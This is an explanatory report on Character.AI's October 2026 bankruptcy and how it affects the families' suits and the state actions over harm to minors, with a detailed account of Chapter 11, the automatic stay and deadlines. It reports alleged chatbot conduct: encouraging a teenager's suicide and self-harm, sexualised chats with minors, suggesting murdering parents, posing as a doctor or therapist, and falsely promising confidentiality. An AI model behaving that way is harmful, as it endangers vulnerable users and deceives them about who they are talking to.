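# The child-safety and wrongful-death lawsuits against Character.AI after its Chapter 11 filing

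## The company, its bankruptcy and how Chapter 11 works

Character.AI is an app and website where people chat with artificial characters, most of them written by other users. Its maker, Character Technologies, Inc., filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, while families and state governments were pursuing it over harm to minors. A bankruptcy filing halts most lawsuits against the filing company and brings everyone with a claim on its money before one court. The families' remaining options, including whom they can still ask to pay, now depend on bankruptcy law as much as on the injury law under which they first sued.

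Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, both former Google employees, founded Character.AI in November 2021. Users could talk to celebrity personas and fictional characters or design their own companion. The bots closely imitate human conversation and even describe their own gestures and facial expressions. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint against the company quotes marketing copy that describes the characters as "good at pretending to be real". Harrison Dupré (2026) reports in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* that by March 2023 the company had a valuation of more than a billion dollars and no revenue. The founders and dozens of colleagues left for Google in 2024 as part of a $2.7 billion deal, and the company continued without them.

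Character.AI had more than 20 million monthly active users, according to Kentucky's complaint. Harrison Dupré reported in *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data* (2026) that state attorneys general count over 21 million US accounts whose conversations the company has kept, and attribute 2.1 million of those accounts, about one in ten, to minors. The true share may be higher, since children can give a false age when they sign up.

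In 2024 a Florida mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, and other families later sued too. The company added pop-up messages that pointed users to mental health resources. In October 2025 it announced that it would end open-ended chat for anyone under 18 and let them make only one-off stories and videos. *Character.ai files for bankruptcy following lawsuits alleging ties to teen suicides* (2026), a CNN report by Clare Duffy reprinted in Egypt Independent, describes these changes. It also reports that Karandeep Anand, who became chief executive in 2025 with a brief to improve the company's reputation on safety, left for Disney in September 2026. Colin Adams was chief executive when the company filed for bankruptcy.

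### Why the company filed

Adams explained the company's finances in a declaration to the bankruptcy court. The figures below are Adams's, as the technology outlet 404 Media reported them and Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Files for Chapter 11 in Delaware* (2026) relays them. The monthly averages for 2026 are the eight-month totals divided by eight.

| Item | Period | Per month |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 2024 | $13.8 million |
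| Computing | 2025 | $10 million |
| Computing | January to August 2026 | about $7 million ($56.1 million in all) |
| Salaries and benefits | January to August 2026 | about $2.5 million ($19.7 million in all) |
| Subscription revenue | at its peak | $2.8 million |
| Revenue from all sources | at its peak | $5.3 million |
| Loss | August 2026 | $8 to 9 million |

Computing was the company's largest expense because it paid for processor time whenever a user sent a message, and most users paid nothing. It mainly sold a subscription for $9.99 a month, then added advertising in mid-2025 and in-app purchases in early 2026. According to PYMNTS's *Character.AI Explores Sale or New Funding Amid Rising Costs*, the company was considering a sale or a new funding round in 2025, when it expected revenue to reach an annual rate of $50 million. That is a little over $4 million a month, while computing cost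 $10 million a month.

Management reduced the bill by moving the work to cheaper processors, cutting staff, and adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download, instead of developing its own large models. Some users noticed the changes, and 404 Media described an app with many more advertisements, new content filters, age verification and a replacement model that one user found "lobotomized". Adams told the court that many employees had quit because they doubted the company would last.

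The company emphasised its legal problems more in public than in court. In a public statement quoted in CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026), Adams cited "significant legal, regulatory and operational headwinds", listing the legal ones first. In an application to the court on 13 October, the company began with the expense of the business, saying that its high costs, "coupled with potential litigation related liabilities and regulatory engagement", had left it without enough cash to continue in its present form. *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work* (Koebler, 2026) reports that the company also said in its filings that legal costs contributed to the bankruptcy, but that the business was unsustainable even without them.

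The figures support that last claim. Even peak revenue, $5.3 million a month, would not have covered the average monthly computing bill in 2026, the lowest of the three years, let alone salaries and legal fees. But these are the company's own figures, and Bot Mutiny reports none for legal spending, so it is unclear how much of the monthly loss went to litigation. Open claims over the deaths of children presumably also make a company harder to fund, though the reported figures don't measure that effect. Koebler points out that other AI companies with similar costs survive because they keep raising money or can draw on advertising profits from elsewhere.

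### The case in Delaware

The case is No. 26-11603 in the United States Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware, before Judge Brendan Shannon. Law360's *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney* reports that the company has debts of more than $50 million. The company estimated its assets at between $50 million and $100 million. Such early estimates are rough, and the company had not yet filed its detailed schedules of assets and liabilities when it gave them. The auction is a better guide to value. On 2 December, the company announced two winning bids totaling a little over $52 million in cash and other consideration in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026).

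On the night of the filing, Character Technologies told users in *An Update on Character.ai* (2026) that it wanted a court-supervised sale of all or nearly all of its assets, and that it would wind the platform down if no bidder offered to keep it running. It expected to finish by early December. The choice between reorganising and selling affects how injured families could be paid. Many companies use Chapter 11 to shed debt and carry on. A company that does this may go on earning, and can pay its creditors over several years from those earnings. When a company sells everything, its creditors share the sale price, any remaining cash, and whatever the company can recover from insurers or others it has a right to sue.

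### How a Chapter 11 case runs

A failing company has two main options under American bankruptcy law. Under Chapter 7, a trustee takes over, closes the business and sells its assets. Under Chapter 11, the company stays open under court supervision while it works out how to deal with its debts.

A Chapter 11 case usually begins when the company files a petition. It does not have to prove that it is insolvent. Once it files, the company becomes the "debtor", and everything it owned becomes the "estate", which it must manage for the benefit of its creditors. Character Technologies' estate includes its software, brand and contracts. It also includes the company's rights to sue others, which can be valuable when a company has failed. The petition also triggers the automatic stay, which halts lawsuits and debt collection against the debtor.

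A company's existing management normally keeps control after a Chapter 11 filing, according to a creditors' guide from the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke, though in complex cases a restructuring officer may assist or replace the most senior managers. The company, now called a "debtor in possession", can pay staff and serve customers as usual, but it needs the judge's permission for anything out of the ordinary, above all selling the business. In the first days of a case, it asks the court for routine orders. Character Technologies, for example, filed a motion about its utility services and asked to appoint Stretto to send out notices and keep the register of claims. Local rules require such an agent when a debtor has more than 200 parties on its creditor list, as Character Technologies did.

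Each creditor must then file a proof of claim, a form that states how much the debtor owes and why. The order in which creditors collect depends on the kind of debt. A lender with collateral is paid first from that collateral. Certain debts, such as recent wages and some taxes, have priority by statute, and so do the costs of the bankruptcy, including lawyers' and bankers' fees. Whatever is left goes to the holders of general unsecured claims in proportion to what the debtor owes them. An injury claim ordinarily falls into this last group, along with suppliers' unpaid bills.

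The sale can take place long before anyone has settled those claims. Section 363 of the Bankruptcy Code allows a Chapter 11 debtor to sell assets with the judge's approval, without waiting for creditors to vote. A debtor often signs up a first bidder, the "stalking horse", whose offer sets the minimum price, and then holds an auction. Buyers like these sales because the court can order that the assets pass "free and clear", meaning that existing claims attach to the money from the sale instead of the assets. Character Technologies asked for such an order "to the fullest extent authorized", according to its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026).

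That notice also shows how little time there was. The judge approved the rules for the auction on 4 November. Objections to the sale were due on 18 November and bids on 24 November, and the auction followed on 1 December. The hearing on whether to approve the result was set for 3 and 4 December but has been moved to 7 and 8 December. Eight weeks from petition to sale hearing is fast, but the company loses $8 million or more a month, so each month of delay leaves less for creditors.

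The bankruptcy case continues after a debtor sells its business. In a standard Chapter 11, the debtor proposes a plan that states what each class of creditor will receive, the creditors vote, and the judge decides whether to confirm it. Stretto, in a guide to another company's bankruptcy, describes the usual successful outcome, in which the business carries on under the plan with less debt. A debtor that has sold its business can hardly do that. After closing, it has money in the bank, some leftover rights and contracts, and its debts. It can propose a liquidating plan, under which a trustee or administrator collects the remaining assets, examines the claims and pays them. The judge can also convert the case to Chapter 7, where a trustee does much the same work without a plan, or dismiss it, which lifts the stay and returns creditors to their ordinary remedies against a company that may have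 nothing left. It is not yet known which of these will follow the sale of Character.AI.

A corporation that liquidates in this way does not get a discharge, the order that cancels any remaining debt. Its creditors could in theory keep pursuing it, but it has nothing left for them to collect, which is why so much of the argument in a case like this one concerns insurers, buyers, founders and business partners.

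### The creditors' committee

Several hundred creditors cannot each hire a lawyer to follow a bankruptcy day by day, so the law provides for an official committee of unsecured creditors to do it for them. The United States Trustee, a Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, selects the members. According to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler's (2022) advice to customers of bankrupt cryptocurrency platforms, the Trustee's office asks the largest unsecured creditors whether they want to serve, and the committee then hires its own lawyers and financial advisers. The estate pays them. A committee can investigate the debtor's conduct, oppose a sale or bargain over its terms, and negotiate the plan. Its members have a duty to all unsecured creditors and may not use the position only for themselves.

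Selection by claim size can work against people with injury claims. Unlike a cloud-computing supplier with an invoice, a family whose case has not reached trial has no agreed figure for its claim, and debtors often list such claims as disputed and of unknown amount. The rule is flexible, however. In a 2024 Texas case, the Office of the United States Trustee sent its *Notice of Formation Meeting for Official Committee of Unsecured Creditors* to creditors it had identified from the debtor's list of its 20 largest unsecured claims "and/or other sources of information", which leaves room to approach a family or its lawyers. The Bankruptcy Code also permits an additional committee where one group of creditors needs its own representation, and people with injury claims have had separate committees in some large bankruptcies.

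Character Technologies told the court in its application of 13 October that no committee existed, but that was only the day after the petition, too early for one. In its sale notice of early November, the company asked for objections to be sent to, among others, the lawyers for "any official committee" that might be appointed. This is standard wording and doesn't show whether a committee existed. It is unclear whether the Trustee has appointed one since then, or whether any injured family sits on it.

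The answer matters to the families. Character Technologies signed a services agreement with Disney on 18 September, the month in which its chief executive left for Disney. On 13 October, one day after the petition, it signed the agreement that made Disney the first stalking horse. A committee's lawyers would examine this kind of history before a sale went through, though there may be nothing wrong with it, since a failing company has to deal with whoever is willing to buy. The timetable gave them little chance to do so. After the deadline of 18 November, the sale notice allowed only narrower objections, such as those about the conduct of the auction or about a winning bidder that had not been a stalking horse. A committee formed after the deadline would need the judge's permission to contest the sale as a whole.

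## The lawsuits that were settled and those still open in October 2026

Six of the injured families who might sit on a creditors' committee had agreed in January to settle five lawsuits. At least one more had sued in August, and its case had barely begun by 12 October. Kentucky was suing the company in its own courts, Pennsylvania's medical board had brought an action over a character that posed as a doctor, and several other states had investigated the company and failed to agree terms with it. No jury had decided any of the family cases, so the families' accounts of what the chatbots did remain allegations.

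### The five suits settled in January 2026

Megan Garcia filed the first lawsuit in October 2024, in the federal court for the Middle District of Florida. She and her co-plaintiff, Sewell Setzer Jr., represent the estate of their son, Sewell Setzer III, who downloaded the app in April 2023 and died in February 2024, aged 14. According to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026), he had been struggling with his mental health, and his mother alleged that a chatbot modeled on a "Game of Thrones" character had sexualized conversations with him and encouraged him to take his own life.

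Tech Policy Press's tracker of technology lawsuits lists several overlapping legal theories in Garcia's case. The main ones treated the chatbot as a dangerous product. One was strict product liability, under which a company must pay for harm caused by a defective product it sells, even without proof that it was careless. Another was negligence, here an alleged failure to take reasonable care of the minors who used the app. The complaint also alleged negligence per se, which means breaking a law that exists to protect people like the victim. Other claims covered the parents' loss of their child's companionship, the profit the defendants allegedly made at the boy's expense, and breaches of Florida's law on deceptive and unfair trade practices.

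Strict liability was the most contested of these theories. JURIST quotes the law professor John McGinnis, who argues that it would discourage companies from releasing AI systems that do more good than harm, because courts see the visible injury and miss benefits spread over many other people. Garcia answered that the harm to minors came from a foreseeable use of the product. Bloomberg Law's *Google, Chatbot Maker to Face Bulk of Suit Over Teen Suicide* (2025) reports that the Florida court let most of the claims go forward in May 2025 and dismissed only some, including intentional infliction of emotional distress. The ruling did not decide whether the company was liable.

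The same lawyers then filed the Texas suit on 9 December 2024. In the *Complaint for Strict Liability, Negligence, Violations of Texas’ Deceptive Trade Practices Act* (2024), two parents, A.F. and A.R., sued on behalf of their children, J.F. and B.R. Besides making the product and consumer claims in its title, the complaint asks for an injunction, a court order to change the defendants' conduct. According to Fortune (2026), one of the settled cases concerned a 17-year-old whose chatbot allegedly encouraged self-harm and suggested that murdering parents was a reasonable response to limits on screen time. Google responded to the Texas filing by saying that it is a separate company from Character.AI (Michigan Public, 2024). The court's stamp numbers the Texas case 2:24-cv-01014, but the first page of the complaint repeats Garcia's case number, apparently by mistake.

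Three more families sued in September 2025. One case concerned Juliana Peralta of Colorado, who died by suicide in November 2023 at age 13. According to her parents' complaint, she first used the chatbots around August of that year. NTD's *Colorado Parents Sue Google and AI Product After Teen Daughter’s Suicide* reports that her parents, Cynthia Montoya and William Peralta, accused the defendants of profiting from harmful design and programming that led to her abuse and exploitation. A Business Wire press release about the suits appears to swap the parents' surnames, since Law360's *Montoya et al v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al* shows that the court lists the case under Montoya.

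The other two September suits concerned children who survived. In Colorado, parents identified as E.S. and K.S. sued on behalf of themselves and a minor, T.S. In the Northern District of New York, a parent identified as P.J. sued on behalf of a minor named in court papers as "Nina" J. Initials and partial names are usual in such cases because federal rules keep children's full names out of public filings.

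Two of the five suits, Garcia's and the Peralta family's, were wrongful-death cases, and the other three were about injuries to living children. All five named Character Technologies, its two founders and Google. The Texas, Colorado and New York families also named Alphabet, Google's parent company. The choice of defendants matters more now than when the families sued, because Character Technologies is the only company they named that is bankrupt.

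On 7 January 2026 the parties told the Florida court that they had settled Garcia's case. The settlement covered the company, both founders and Google. Fortune describes it as a settlement in principle, meaning that the parties had agreed to settle but still had to complete the agreement, and reports that the filings contained no admission of liability. The defendants had also settled the other four cases, according to court documents cited in a CNN report carried by the broadcaster KEYT.

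The parties did not publish the terms, including the total and each defendant's share. Character.AI and Matthew Bergman of the Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle firm that represented the plaintiffs in all five cases, declined to comment on the agreement. The families may lose little in the bankruptcy if Google agreed to pay most of the money, but if Character Technologies still owed a large part of it on 12 October, they could be waiting with its other creditors for a share of what the company has left.

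In a statement quoted by Legal Newsline, the firm described a "comprehensive settlement in principle of all claims in lawsuits filed by families" and credited the company with "innovative and decisive steps" on teenagers' safety over the previous year. It also said that the families and the company would keep working together. Parties often agree the wording of such statements as part of a settlement, so the praise is weak evidence of how safe the app had become. The states gave a much less favourable account nine months later.

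### Why Garcia's case ended twice

Reports give both January 2026 and October 2026 as the date Garcia's case was dismissed, and the court records support both. The January dismissal took the case off the court's active list while the parties finished their settlement agreement. According to JURIST, they had 90 days to finish it or to reopen the case for good cause. Courts often use this arrangement when the parties announce a deal before completing it, since the judge no longer has to prepare for trial and the plaintiff can return to court if the deal fails.

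The work was apparently unfinished when the 90 days ran out on 7 April. On 10 April the court gave the parties more time either to ask for an agreed final order or to reopen the case. The US District Court for the Middle District of Florida's *Order* (2026) of 11 June, which deals with a side dispute about lawyers' fees, mentions this extension in a footnote.

That dispute kept the court file active for months after the case had closed. On 12 February an Orlando firm, Newsome Law, filed a notice of a charging lien, a lawyer's claim to payment from whatever a client recovers. The firm said that one of its employees had worked on the case from about the end of January 2025 and had signed an agreement entitling the lawyers to a percentage of any settlement. According to Law360's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, the firm complained that it had not been kept informed about the deal.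 Garcia and her lawyers asked the court to strike the notice, and the judge ordered Newsome Law to produce documents to support it.

The documents showed that the lawyer was working for a different firm, Newsome Melton, at the time, and they included no signed agreement. The court called the statement about the agreement "demonstrably untrue" and struck the notice. A valid lien would have attached to the money the parents received, so the ruling removed one competing claim on their settlement. The dispute did not concern the chatbot or the company's liability.

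The October date comes from *Character.AI's December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids' Data* (Jones, 2026), an opinion article of 24 November which says that the case was "settled and dismissed last month". The article links to entry 278 on the court's docket, the numbered list of everything filed in a case. The June order on fees is entry 273, and the four entries between them are far too few for a lawsuit that had resumed. Entry 278 is most likely the final order that the parties had been asking for time to obtain.

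Jones gives only the month of the final dismissal, so it may have come before or after the bankruptcy petition. The timing matters little for most purposes because Garcia had stopped litigating in January. It could matter if the company had not yet paid its part of the settlement, or if the agreement depended on a step the parties had not taken by 12 October.

Law360's pages on the Colorado suits, including *E.S. et al v Character Technologies, Inc. et al*, list the settlement news of January 2026, but it is unclear when the courts in Colorado, New York and Texas entered final dismissals in the other four cases. The Texas, T.S. and "Nina" J. cases may have taken longer to end than an ordinary settled case because the injured are minors. In many states a judge must approve a child's settlement and check that it serves the child's interests.

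### The family suit still open

On 13 August 2026, two months before the bankruptcy, the law firm Gibbs Mura filed a suit in the federal court for the Northern District of California. Like the earlier families' suits, it named Character Technologies, Google, Shazeer and De Freitas as the main defendants. According to the firm's announcement (Gibbs Mura, 2026), the complaint blames the app's design, alleging that characters that simulate emotional intimacy make young users dependent on them, encourage excessive use and blur the line between fantasy and reality.

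The announcement, which is partly an advertisement for clients, lists harms that the app "can contribute to": addiction, social isolation, depression, self-harm, suicidal thoughts, sexual exploitation and disordered eating. It does not specify which of these the plaintiff suffered, and it reports no death. The suit was 60 days old when the company filed for bankruptcy, so the court had probably not ruled on anything of substance.

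No wrongful-death suit appears to be in active litigation as of 12 October 2026. Both known death cases were part of the January settlement, and the open California suit concerns injuries. Other suits may also be open. The law center's statement refers to "all claims in lawsuits filed by families", which seems to cover every family that had sued by then, but Legal Newsline takes it to mean the claims that the center itself had filed. Another firm could have had its own case, and any family could have sued between January and October.

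A minor identified as A.D. and a person named Nicole Spense have also appeared in the bankruptcy case. Gibbs Mura's announcement does not name its client, so it is unclear whether A.D. is the child in the California suit. Spense's connection to the litigation is also unclear.

The number of families with a possible claim is probably much larger than the number that have sued. Gibbs Mura's *Character.AI Lawsuits for Child and Teen Harm* invites inquiries from parents whose children went to hospital for self-harm or another mental health crisis, were sexually solicited on the platform, or withdrew from friends and family because of a relationship with a character. It says families "still have time to take action" and discusses time limits for wrongful-death and injury claims. Those limits vary by state, and many states suspend them while an injured child is under 18. People who have never sued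 a company can therefore be among its creditors, but a bankruptcy court sets its own deadline for them.

The firm does not plan to combine these claims in a class action, in which a few people sue on behalf of everyone in a similar position. It says that each family's experience is different and that individual cases let families seek compensation for their own injuries. That is reasonable for injuries this varied, but it means that a family that has not filed has no representative in the California case.

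### Kentucky and Pennsylvania

Kentucky's attorney general sued on 8 January 2026, one day after the families' settlement became public. The complaint was well under way before then, so the suit doesn't appear to have been a response to the settlement. A footnote in the complaint cites a page of the company's website that the state's lawyers last visited on 4 November 2025.

The case, No. 26-CI-00029, is before Judge Phillip Shepherd in Franklin Circuit Court, a state court in Frankfort. The Kentucky Attorney General's complaint accuses Character Technologies and both founders of "unfair, deceptive, and dangerous acts and practices" and says that they marketed the app as harmless entertainment. Google is not a defendant. The complaint also covers children's data. According to Jones, it alleges that the company failed to get verifiable consent from the parents of children under 13, used minors'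 personal and emotional disclosures to improve its model, and concealed this use.

A family suing the company must show that the app injured its child, which is especially difficult when the child already had mental health problems. A state suing under consumer-protection law can instead focus on how the company sold its product and whether its statements were true. If the state wins, the court can usually order the company to change its conduct and pay penalties to the state, but a family in Kentucky would still need its own claim to recover for its child's injuries.

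Pennsylvania's action raises a narrower issue. According to a later filing by the states, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026), the state's medical board accused the company on 1 May 2026 of letting a character claim to be a licensed medical doctor. Such a claim can harm adults as well as children, so the action could affect how the app treats both. It is unclear what penalty the board wanted, or whether it had reached a decision by October.

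According to the same filing, Kentucky's attorney general was the only attorney general who had sued. This is consistent with the Pennsylvania action, which the medical board brought.

### The investigations by other states

Several states, including Illinois, began investigating Character.AI after Garcia sued in 2024, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026). The investigators told the bankruptcy court that they had found possible violations: characters posing as licensed professionals, sexual, violent and self-harm content reaching minors, weak age checks, misleading statements about safety, and breaches of state privacy laws.

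Some of the evidence came from outside groups. Jones describes a test by two consumer organisations, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, in which a chatbot posing as a therapist promised that anything the user shared would stay "just between you and me". The states also cited Common Sense Media, a non-profit that reviews media for families, which rated the app an "Unacceptable" risk for teenagers. Such tests can show what the app could produce, but establishing how often real children received the same responses would take the company's own records.

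The states tried to settle before suing. According to their court notice of 14 October, they worked with the company on terms but "could not reach agreement" before it filed for bankruptcy. The notice does not include the company's account of the talks. A settlement might have included safety commitments that a court could enforce. Without one, the states entered the bankruptcy case with no order binding the company and only their own findings, which no court had tested.

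The attorneys general of 39 states and the District of Columbia signed the notice. Not all of them had investigated, since the Illinois announcement says only that "several" had. A state could join simply to protect its residents' data in the sale. Bot Mutiny says the notice was neither a lawsuit nor a formal objection, and the states kept the right to bring enforcement actions later. By November the group had grown to 41 states and the District of Columbia. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names them all, and Texas, where two of the families sued, is not among them.

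The states judged the company's safety changes much more harshly than the law center had in its January statement. They said the ban on open-ended chat for minors protected only those the company correctly identified as minors, that users could get around it, and that it did not cover a feature called Stories. Their most serious objection was that the ban was voluntary, so the company or a later owner could reverse it. The two accounts differ partly because the families had settled claims about past injuries, while the states wanted rules that would bind whoever ran the app next.

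### Where each case stood

The table gives the position on 12 October 2026. "Founders" means Shazeer and De Freitas.

| Case | Court and number | Defendants | Relief sought | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garcia | Federal court, Middle District of Florida, 6:24-cv-01903 | Company, founders, Google | Damages for a death | Settled and closed in January; final dismissal in October, day unclear |
| A.F. and A.R. (the Texas families) | Federal court, Eastern District of Texas, 2:24-cv-01014 | Company, founders, Google, Alphabet | Damages for injuries to two children; an injunction | Settled in principle in January; date of final dismissal unclear |
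| Montoya (the Peralta family) | Federal court, District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02907 | Company, founders, Google, Alphabet | Damages for a death | Settled in principle in January; date of final dismissal unclear |
| E.S. and K.S. (for T.S.) | Federal court, District of Colorado, 1:25-cv-02906 | Company, founders, Google, Alphabet | Damages for injury | Settled in principle in January; date of final dismissal unclear |
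| P.J. (for "Nina" J.) | Federal court, Northern District of New York | Company, founders, Google, Alphabet | Damages for injury | Settled in principle in January; date of final dismissal unclear |
| Gibbs Mura's client | Federal court, Northern District of California | Company, founders, Google | Damages for injury | Open; filed 13 August |
| Kentucky | Franklin Circuit Court, 26-CI-00029 | Company, founders | Enforcement of state consumer law | Open; filed 8 January |
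| Pennsylvania medical board | Forum unclear | Presumably the company | Action over a character posing as a doctor | Begun 1 May; outcome unclear |
| Investigations by several states | None | None yet; the company was under investigation | Safety and privacy terms | Talks had failed; no lawsuit |

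## How the automatic stay halts the families' suits

The bankruptcy petition immediately stopped the California family's claims against Character Technologies, before any judge had considered them. Section 362(a) of the Bankruptcy Code imposes this automatic stay in every case. The stay gives a failing company time to deal with its debts and prevents the first creditors to reach court from taking everything.

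Character Technologies was also looking for a buyer. Its investment banker, Adam Dunayer, told the court that an earlier bank had approached about 28 potential buyers and investors and received one proposal, which did not lead to a deal. In his declaration, Dunayer explained that "the litigation and regulatory overhang on Character was too great" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Character.ai drew one unusable offer from 28 potential buyers*). The stay leaves the claims in place but keeps the cost of defending them from rising while the company searches for a buyer.

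### What families may not do

Nobody may start or continue a lawsuit against the debtor over something it did before the petition, or enforce a judgment already won in one. Any other attempt to collect a debt from before the petition is also barred, from seizing a bank account to sending a lawyer's letter that demands payment. This last rule could affect the families who settled in January. If the company still owed any of them money on 12 October, they cannot sue or press for it and must claim it in the bankruptcy. Governments can often continue their cases under the police power exception, but families have no equivalent.

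The stay covers claims that arose before the petition, but it is harder to determine when a claim arose for a slow psychological injury than for a car crash. The Third Circuit, the federal appeals court whose rulings bind Delaware's bankruptcy judges, considered a similar problem in *In re Grossman's* (2010), in which a woman fell ill from asbestos years after the seller's bankruptcy. It held that a claim arises when the person is exposed to the harmful product, even if the illness appears later. Under this rule, a teenager who used Character.AI in 2025 and becomes ill in 2027 would probably have a claim that arose before the petition.

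The company kept the app running after it filed, and the stay does not block lawsuits over its conduct after 12 October. Under 28 U.S.C. section 959(a), people can sue a debtor in possession over how it runs its business, although a winning plaintiff would still need the bankruptcy court's permission to seize estate property. A child who used the app both before and after the filing might have one claim that is stayed and one that is not, and a court would then have to work out which period caused which harm.

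The stay also halts discovery, the compulsory exchange of evidence before trial, when a family seeks evidence for its claims against the company. It is less clear whether a family can demand the company's records for use against Google. In *In re Miller* (2001), a panel of bankruptcy appeal judges in the Ninth Circuit, which includes California, allowed discovery from a debtor for claims against other defendants. Some courts elsewhere have protected debtors more. This matters because the company's chat records are likely to be among the most important evidence in any of these cases. It may be easier to get evidence from former employees. Rijo reports that Disney has taken on most of the company's staff. The stay does not excuse them from testifying about Google or the founders.

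### The California suit, part by part

Of the four main defendants in the California suit, only Character Technologies is bankrupt. In a suit like this, courts look at each claim separately. The Third Circuit took that approach in *Maritime Electric v. United Jersey Bank* (1991), and the Ninth Circuit followed it in *Parker v. Bain* (1995). The table applies this approach to the California suit.

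| Part of the suit | Does the stay stop it? | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Claims against Character Technologies | Yes | The family can file a proof of claim or ask for relief from stay |
| The company's own answers, motions and appeals in the suit | Yes | They wait until the stay ends or the bankruptcy court lifts it |
| Demands for company records, for use against the company | Yes | They wait too, but the company should preserve the records |
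| Demands for the same records, for use against Google or the founders | Unclear | A judge may have to decide |
| Claims against Google | No | They go on unless a court orders a pause |
| Claims against Shazeer and De Freitas | No | They go on unless a court orders a pause |
| A demand by Google or a founder that the company reimburse them | Yes | They can file their own proofs of claim |
| Adding another defendant that is not bankrupt | No | The California court's ordinary rules apply |
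| A claim over the company's conduct after 12 October | No | The family can sue, but cannot seize estate property without permission |

The court could still pause the remaining claims, since every federal court has the power to pause its own cases. Google could argue that a trial without the company would waste time because a second court might have to hear the same evidence later. The family could oppose a pause, or ask the judge to sever the claims against the company into a separate case so that the rest can proceed.

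Going ahead without the company is risky for the family because, in many states, a jury can assign part of the blame to a company that is not in the courtroom, which can reduce what the other defendants pay. Google and the founders would have good reason to blame Character Technologies, and nobody at the trial would have much reason to defend it.

A debtor or trustee that wants to protect other defendants usually has to ask the court for an order. Law360's *CTN Holdings, Inc* describes one such request from April 2026, in which the trustee for the bankrupt financial company Aspiration Partners tried to block investors' California fraud suit against a co-founder and others. The heading of the U.S. Bankruptcy Court for the District of Delaware's *In re CTN Holdings, Inc., et al* (2026) shows that the trustee relied on both the stay and section 105(a), which gives the court a general power to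 issue orders. The trustee probably would not have needed an injunction if the stay had clearly covered the co-founder.

### Breaches, and how long the stay lasts

The stay binds even people who don't know about the bankruptcy. A family that sued Character Technologies on 13 October without knowing about the petition would have breached the stay, but would probably only have wasted its effort. The Ninth Circuit treats a step taken in breach of the stay as void. The Third Circuit treats it as voidable, so a judge can let it stand for good reason. The two rules differ less in practice because section 362(d) allows a bankruptcy judge to annul the stay retroactively, which can validate the step.

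A lawyer who knows about the bankruptcy and continues the suit anyway takes a bigger risk. Section 362(k) allows "an individual" injured by a deliberate breach of the stay to recover the resulting losses, including legal fees, and in some cases punitive damages. The Third Circuit counts a corporation as an individual for this purpose, but the Ninth Circuit does not. Bankruptcy courts in both circuits can also punish a breach as contempt.

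The stay on a lawsuit normally lasts until the bankruptcy case is closed or dismissed, or the judge grants or denies a discharge. The sale will not end it. If the judge approves the winning bids, the buyers' money will replace the assets in the estate, and the stay will protect that money in the same way. Conversion to Chapter 7 would not end the stay either. If the company instead proposes a liquidating plan, it will probably ask for an injunction to protect the remaining money from lawsuits after the stay ends. Such plans usually include one because a company that liquidates does not receive a discharge.

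### Asking for relief from stay

A family that doesn't want to wait can ask the Delaware bankruptcy court for relief from stay. Section 362(d)(1) requires the judge to grant relief "for cause", but it gives only one example of cause, which concerns creditors with an interest in particular property. Delaware judges have filled the gap with a balancing test from *In re Rexene Products* (1992). They consider:

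- whether continuing the lawsuit would cause great prejudice to the debtor or the estate
- whether the hardship to the plaintiff of waiting considerably outweighs the hardship to the debtor of litigating
- whether the plaintiff has some probability of winning.

Even a slight probability of winning can be enough to support lifting the stay. The Florida court's May 2025 decision to let most of Megan Garcia's claims go forward helps the California family, whose complaint makes similar allegations about the app's design.

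The family would find it harder to show that the balance of hardship favors them. Judges lift the stay more readily for a case that is close to trial, where waiting would waste years of preparation, but the California suit was 60 days old. Character Technologies had lost most of its staff and had about eight weeks to sell itself, so it could plausibly argue that defending an injury case would divert people and money from the sale.

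That argument will weaken once the sale closes, but the family's position could also get worse by then. The winning bid for the consumer platform covers the website, the apps and the AI models, according to *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction*. Evidence of how the characters behaved could therefore pass to the new owner, Smirks and Pangs Acquisition, or disappear when it changes the models. The family could separately ask for an order preserving the records, which is a much smaller request than permission to resume the whole suit.

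Judges who grant relief from the stay in injury cases often limit it to insurance money. The family can continue the lawsuit and prove what the company owes, but can collect only from the company's liability insurer. Other creditors lose little, because the insurer's money would not normally have gone to them. Anything above the insured amount remains a general unsecured claim. A debtor may still object if it would have to pay a large deductible or the first part of its defence costs. It is unclear what insurance Character Technologies has.

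### Which deadlines pause

Every state sets a time limit for injury and death claims, and the stay prevents families who have not yet sued from suing the company while that time passes.

Section 108(c) of the Bankruptcy Code gives families some protection, but it doesn't pause the time limit for suing. If that limit had not expired when the company filed for bankruptcy, a family can sue until the normal deadline or until 30 days after notice that the stay has ended, whichever is later. For example, if a family's normal deadline was 1 December 2026 and it receives the notice on 1 June 2027, it has until 1 July 2027 to sue. If its normal deadline was 1 March 2028, that date still applies.

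State law may give families still more time to sue. California, for example, excludes from its filing period any time when a statute prohibited the lawsuit. A California family with the March 2028 deadline might therefore regain the months between the petition and the end of the stay.

Section 108(c) extends the time for claims against the debtor, but not for claims against Google or the founders. The stay does not prevent a family from suing anyone other than the debtor. A family that waits for the bankruptcy to finish could therefore miss the deadline for suing Google and be left with a claim against a company with no money.

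The extra time that many states give injured children applies to every defendant. In California and Texas, the usual two-year limit for an injury claim does not start until the child turns 18, so most children can sue until their 20th birthday. In Florida, the time limit usually runs even while the child is a minor if the child has a parent who could sue on the child's behalf.

Parents have less time to bring their own claims. The parents of a child who died in California in January 2025 would normally have to sue Google by January 2027, regardless of the bankruptcy case in Delaware. They might get longer if they could persuade a court that they had no reason to connect the death with the app until later.

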